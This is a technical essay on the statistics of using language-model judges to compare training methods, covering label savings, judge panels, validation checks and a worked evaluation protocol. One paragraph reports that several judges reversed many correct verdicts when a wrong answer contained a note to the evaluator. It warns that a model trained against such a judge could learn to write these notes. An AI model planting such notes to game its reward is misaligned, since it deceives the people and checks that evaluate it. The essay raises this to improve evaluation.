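With a weight of 1, the judge makes the estimate noisier than the labels alone would. Its verdicts differ from people's on 30% of the labelled prompts, which adds more noise than the 805 further verdicts remove. In this example, a weight of 1 helps only if agreement is above about 81%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the best weight as C / (V_J(1 + n/N)), which is 0.32 here. Using the best weight never makes the estimate worse than the labels alone.

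Even with the best weight, the judge's verdicts provide only as much information as 29 human labels. At AlpacaEval's listed prices, 29 crowd labels cost about $9, and running the judge on all 1,005 prompts costs $4 to $15.

### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same data can do better. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. In the balanced case, ρ is 2a − 1.

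| Agreement with people | What 200 labels are worth with 805 further verdicts | With unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 208 | 210 |
| 70% | 229 | 238 |
| 80% | 281 | 313 |
| 85% | 329 | 392 |
| 95% | 569 | 1,053 |

The 61% row is roughly how often Arena voters agreed with twelve unanimous judges, so a judge would save almost nothing there.

The paper's best-known result is that the correction saves at most half the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses. Suppose a model answers 90% of exam questions correctly. A judge that approves every answer agrees with the answer key 90% of the time but provides no information. A better judge might catch every wrong answer but also reject some correct ones, amounting to 10% of all answers. It also agrees with the key 90% of the time, but half its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and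 the key is 0.44, so it can save 44% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5 as long as the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the model's score.

This limit does not directly apply when comparing two similar training methods, because the "score" is then a win rate near 50%, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The relevant limit is the one in the table, which depends on the correlation. In practice the two limits may lead to similar conclusions. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of expert labels for some models, but never fully doubled it. Earlier applications of the correction to model evaluation rarely gained more than 50%.

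A judge that is much stronger than the models it judges can save far more labels. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the gain rises from a factor of 2 to 2/ε. In tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the gain exceeded a factor of 2 mainly when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Method papers often use a frontier judge and a model with about 8 billion parameters, so they might seem to benefit in this way. If the small model answers 60% of questions correctly and the judge grades 95% of answers correctly, each label could be worth up to five.

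*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning picks the correct answer on 94.7% of pairs in JudgeBench, where each question has a correct answer. On MT-Bench pairs labelled by people, the judges tested, which did not include Opus, agreed with the human choice only 80% to 86% of the time. At that level of agreement, adding a judge's verdicts makes each human label worth at most 1.6 to 2.1 times as much.

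A perfect judge would not do much better, because individual human labels are noisy. The MT-Bench experts agreed with each other 81% of the time when neither chose a tie. If every pair has a better answer and the experts make mistakes independently, each expert is right about 89% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with an expert about 89% of the time, and could make each human label worth at most 2.6 labels.

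Researchers also can't collect one set of labels and reuse it for every new method, because the judge's bias may differ between methods. A high agreement rate does not rule that out. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. That is a worst case, but they also give a more concrete example, in which they created improved versions of a Claude model by replacing some of its wrong MMLU answers with correct ones. Scoring these versions against GPT-4's answers badly scrambled their ranking, even though 84% of GPT-4's answers were right, because a version lost points for correctly answering questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

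### Using the judge only where it is reliable

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, argue that corrections gain so little because they treat all verdicts alike. A judge may be accurate on some prompts and useless on others, and the useless verdicts dilute the rest. They propose using only the verdicts on prompts where the judge is informative. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to labelled and unlabelled prompts.

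Suppose half the prompts are mathematics questions, on which the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, and the rest are creative requests, on which it agrees 50% of the time. Overall agreement is 70%, as before, so using every verdict makes 200 labels worth 229. If the researcher replaces each verdict on a creative request with 50%, the labels are worth 269. Xu and Sun use the data to estimate where the verdicts are informative, but with only 200 labels it may be safer to choose the categories in advance, since a filter fitted to so few labels could mostly follow noise.

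Researchers can also use a judge's error rates to correct its results. Suppose the judge chooses A on 75% of the prompts where people prefer A, and on 35% of those where people prefer B. If people are evenly split, the judge will choose A 55% of the time. Working backwards from that 55% gives people's actual preference for A, (0.55 − 0.35) / (0.75 − 0.35) = 50%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds on such error rates and lets them vary between groups of answers. The simple version is fragile because dividing by 0.40 turns a 1-point error in the judge's share into a 2.5-point error in the estimate. The estimate will also be wrong if the error rates come from other models whose answers the judge treats differently.

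### Panels of judges

Using several judges is a popular alternative that needs no human labels. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) combined three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders (kappa) was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

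However, GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. The task also only involved checking whether an answer matched a reference. On Arena-Hard prompts, which are closer to what method papers use, the panel's Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.78, against 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.73 for the best panel member. If the ranking covered the nine models the paper describes, the panel put two more of the 36 pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena than GPT-4 did.

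The case for using a panel of judges depends on the judges making independent mistakes. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 90% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent judges are, using nine models from seven families and four tests. Three of the tests covered inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer for each item. The fourth was RewardBench.

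If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the MNLI inference test φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/φ, or 2.6.

| Test | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
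| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time. Models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Step-by-step reasoning made the correlation stronger.

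Many items are ambiguous, so some of these shared errors may be defensible minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. The comparison with the best single judge is also a little unfair to the panel, because identifying that judge requires knowing the answers. On MNLI the panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points, so a panel is a reasonable choice for someone who has no labels and doesn't know which judge to trust.

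Averaging scores across a panel of judges reduces only the biases that the judges don't share. If nine judges all overrate method A by 3 points because models trained with it write longer answers, and each judge also has an independent bias that is typically 4 points in either direction, the panel's average will still overrate A by about 3 points, give or take 1.3.

A single inaccurate judge can also distort an average. A judge that overrates a method by 24 points raises the average of a three-judge panel by 8. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya and Pan (2026) recommend robust averages, which limit the influence of outliers as a median does. In their tests on 13 open-weight judges, robust averages did better than the plain mean when some judges failed systematically, but the mean did best against ordinary random noise. No average can remove a bias that most of the judges share.

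A panel can also consist of judges that each score one quality. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained a small network to combine ten such scores. It explained 58% of the variance in the target preferences, compared with 50% for the plain average and 35% for the best single judge. The targets came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a child and a professor, so nobody knows yet whether the gain holds for human preferences. A sensible next test would be to train the network on human labels.

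### Is the judge good enough to use?

Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" to run before relying on any judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar measure as the main result, next to raw agreement.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report how far the first-place share is from one half.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, at temperature 0 and without reusing stored answers.
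4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeat reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Step 4 is probably the most valuable, since it would catch judges like Llama 3.3 70B that do well on MT-Bench but badly on JudgeBench. The threshold in step 5 needs adjusting because the published bias scores seem to be doubled. Under the stated formula, the two judges that inspired this step, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, would score roughly 0.10 and 0.06, so both would pass or come close. The protocol also sets no minimum for kappa.

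A formal test can show whether a judge may stand in for a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced one that needs only a modest set of human labels, but the same people have to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a few human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if the mixed labels agree with each other about as well as the all-human labels do. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half the real-world setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

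Passing either kind of check is only weak evidence that a judge is reliable for a particular pair of methods. A judge can be as good as a typical rater on general data and still have a bias of 4 points towards the method that uses more headings. Researchers should therefore run these checks on answers from the methods they are comparing. They can then use the same labels for the prediction-powered correction, without collecting more.

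For prompts with one right answer, an easy way to improve the judge itself is to give it a reference answer. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. With a reference written by GPT-5.6, eleven of them reached 90% to 93% on JudgeBench, about as good as the best reasoning judges. One of them, Jev 1.14, rose from 82% to 91%. But some were easy to manipulate. When the wrong answer included a note to the evaluator, nine of the models reversed between 17% and 49% of their correct verdicts. Using such a judge as a training reward could teach a model to write such notes.

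### Testing the model as a judge instead

AlignEval, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests a model as a judge instead of judging its answers. It measures how well the model's verdicts on 2,671 fixed pairs of answers match stored labels, based on the idea that a model that recognises good answers will also tend to write them. Across 15 models, the rankings by judging ability and by answer quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o supplying the standard for both rankings. These figures exclude the pairs, at least half of the total, on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. With those pairs included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74.

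In AlignEval, no judge reads the tested model's answers, so the model can't gain from length or formatting, and testing a new model doesn't require paying for a judge. But a language model still wrote the labels. The version with GPT-4o's labels ranks an earlier GPT-4o second of 23 models, and the version with Claude's labels ranks a Claude model first. AlignEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.86 or 0.89, depending on the labels. Averaging its ranking with IFEval's raises the correlation to 0.95, but IFEval alone reaches 0.92.

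AlignEval seems a poor choice for comparing training methods. Liu and colleagues tested it on different models, not on one model trained with several methods. Preference optimisation may improve how a model writes without changing how well it judges, and AlignEval would miss that improvement. Conversely, the researchers warn that fine-tuning a model to judge could raise its score without improving its answers. Arena voters ranked Llama 3 8B slightly above Llama 3.1 8B, but the models scored 6.4 and 25.8 respectively on the GPT-4o version of AlignEval.

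### Controlling the training runs

A perfect judge would still give a misleading answer if the training runs were not comparable. Training with another random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, produces a somewhat different model. If win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the gap between one run of each method has a standard error of 2.8 points from the seeds alone. More prompts or better judges cannot reduce this error, but using five runs of each method would reduce it to 1.3 points.

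Both methods also need the same number of tuning attempts. The final test should not reuse the prompts used to choose the settings, or a judge that helped choose the settings, the checkpoint or the training data. If a method's lead shrinks a lot under a held-out judge, the method was probably fitted to the first judge. A lead that holds may still reflect a bias the two judges share. In Han and Kim's study, a second judge helped only by filtering out a bad judge's mistakes.

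A paper that compares a new method with several others needs to correct for the number of comparisons, m. Subramanian uses Holm's procedure, which is less strict than requiring every p-value to be below 0.05/m. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.200, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so the first two comparisons count as significant, whereas only the first would with a fixed limit of 0.017.

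Subramanian also resamples whole prompts when calculating confidence intervals, keeping all the verdicts on a prompt together. This avoids the double counting that probably made the Arena-Hard intervals in the AlphaPO paper too narrow.

Finally, a claim about a method in general needs evidence from more than one model size, because the ranking of methods can change between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, as Li found in a comparison that didn't use a judge.

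### A worked protocol for two methods

Suppose a researcher is comparing a new method, A, with DPO and would think A worth switching to if people preferred its answers on at least 55% of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

Part of that comes from the training runs. Say the true preference for A varies by 2 points between pairs of runs, where a pair is one run of each method. Five pairs then contribute 0.9 points, which leaves 1.55 for the choice of prompts. Human labels alone would need about 1,050 prompts. With a judge and 4,000 further prompts, the number depends on how often the judge agrees with people:

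| Agreement | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| No judge | 1,050 |
| 70% | 910 |
| 80% | 730 |
| 85% | 600 |
| 90% | 445 |

The comparison could then go as follows.

1. Before training, write down the 55% target, the tests to run and the largest acceptable loss on each.
2. Start both methods from the same model and the same preference pairs. Try 12 settings for each and choose the best with a development judge on 500 prompts.
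3. Train five new runs of each method with the chosen settings and different seeds.
4. Collect about 4,900 prompts that played no part in training or tuning, and divide them evenly among the five pairs of runs.
5. Have people label 100 randomly chosen prompts, with the answers in random order and the methods' names hidden. Compare these labels with the verdicts of a held-out judge to estimate agreement, then collect the remaining labels the table calls for.
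6. Have the held-out judge decide every prompt in both orders, count contradictory verdicts as ties, and calculate the corrected estimate with the best weight.
7. Run tests with known answers for knowledge, instruction following and safety, and apply Holm's correction to the results.
8. Repeat the comparison at a second model size, or limit the claim to the first.

The 100 pilot labels can count towards the total, because the researcher uses them only to measure agreement, not to see which method is ahead. They give a rough estimate of agreement, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points if agreement is 70%. Five pairs of runs also give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary, so the real chance of detecting a 55% preference is somewhat below 80%.

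Step 7 uses IFEval, which has 541 prompts. If the two methods' results differ on 15% of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.7 points. Equal scores would then rule out a loss of more than about 3.3 points, but not a smaller one.

Suppose agreement is 70%, and people prefer A on 54% of the 910 labelled prompts. The judge prefers A on 60% of the same prompts and on 61% of the other 4,000. The best weight is 0.33, so the corrected estimate is 54.3%, with a 95% interval from 50.8% to 57.8%. A is probably better, though perhaps by less than the researcher hoped. Using the judge alone would have given an estimate of 61%, with an interval from 59% to 62% if the researcher had counted only the uncertainty from sampling prompts.

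At AlpacaEval's prices, the 910 labels cost about $270, and the judge's verdicts in both orders cost $40 to $150. Human labels alone would cost about $315, so at 70% agreement it could be cheaper to use the judge only for development and not for the final test. With experts at $1 a label, as in the MT-Bench study, using the judge would save about $140 on labels, which could roughly cover the cost of its verdicts.

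Smaller leads are much harder to establish. To detect a 52% preference, the standard error would have to be 0.7 points. With five pairs of runs, the variation between runs alone contributes 0.9 points, so no number of labels would be enough. With 16 pairs, the researcher would need 32 training runs and about 9,600 human labels, costing $2,900 at crowd prices, for one comparison at one model size.
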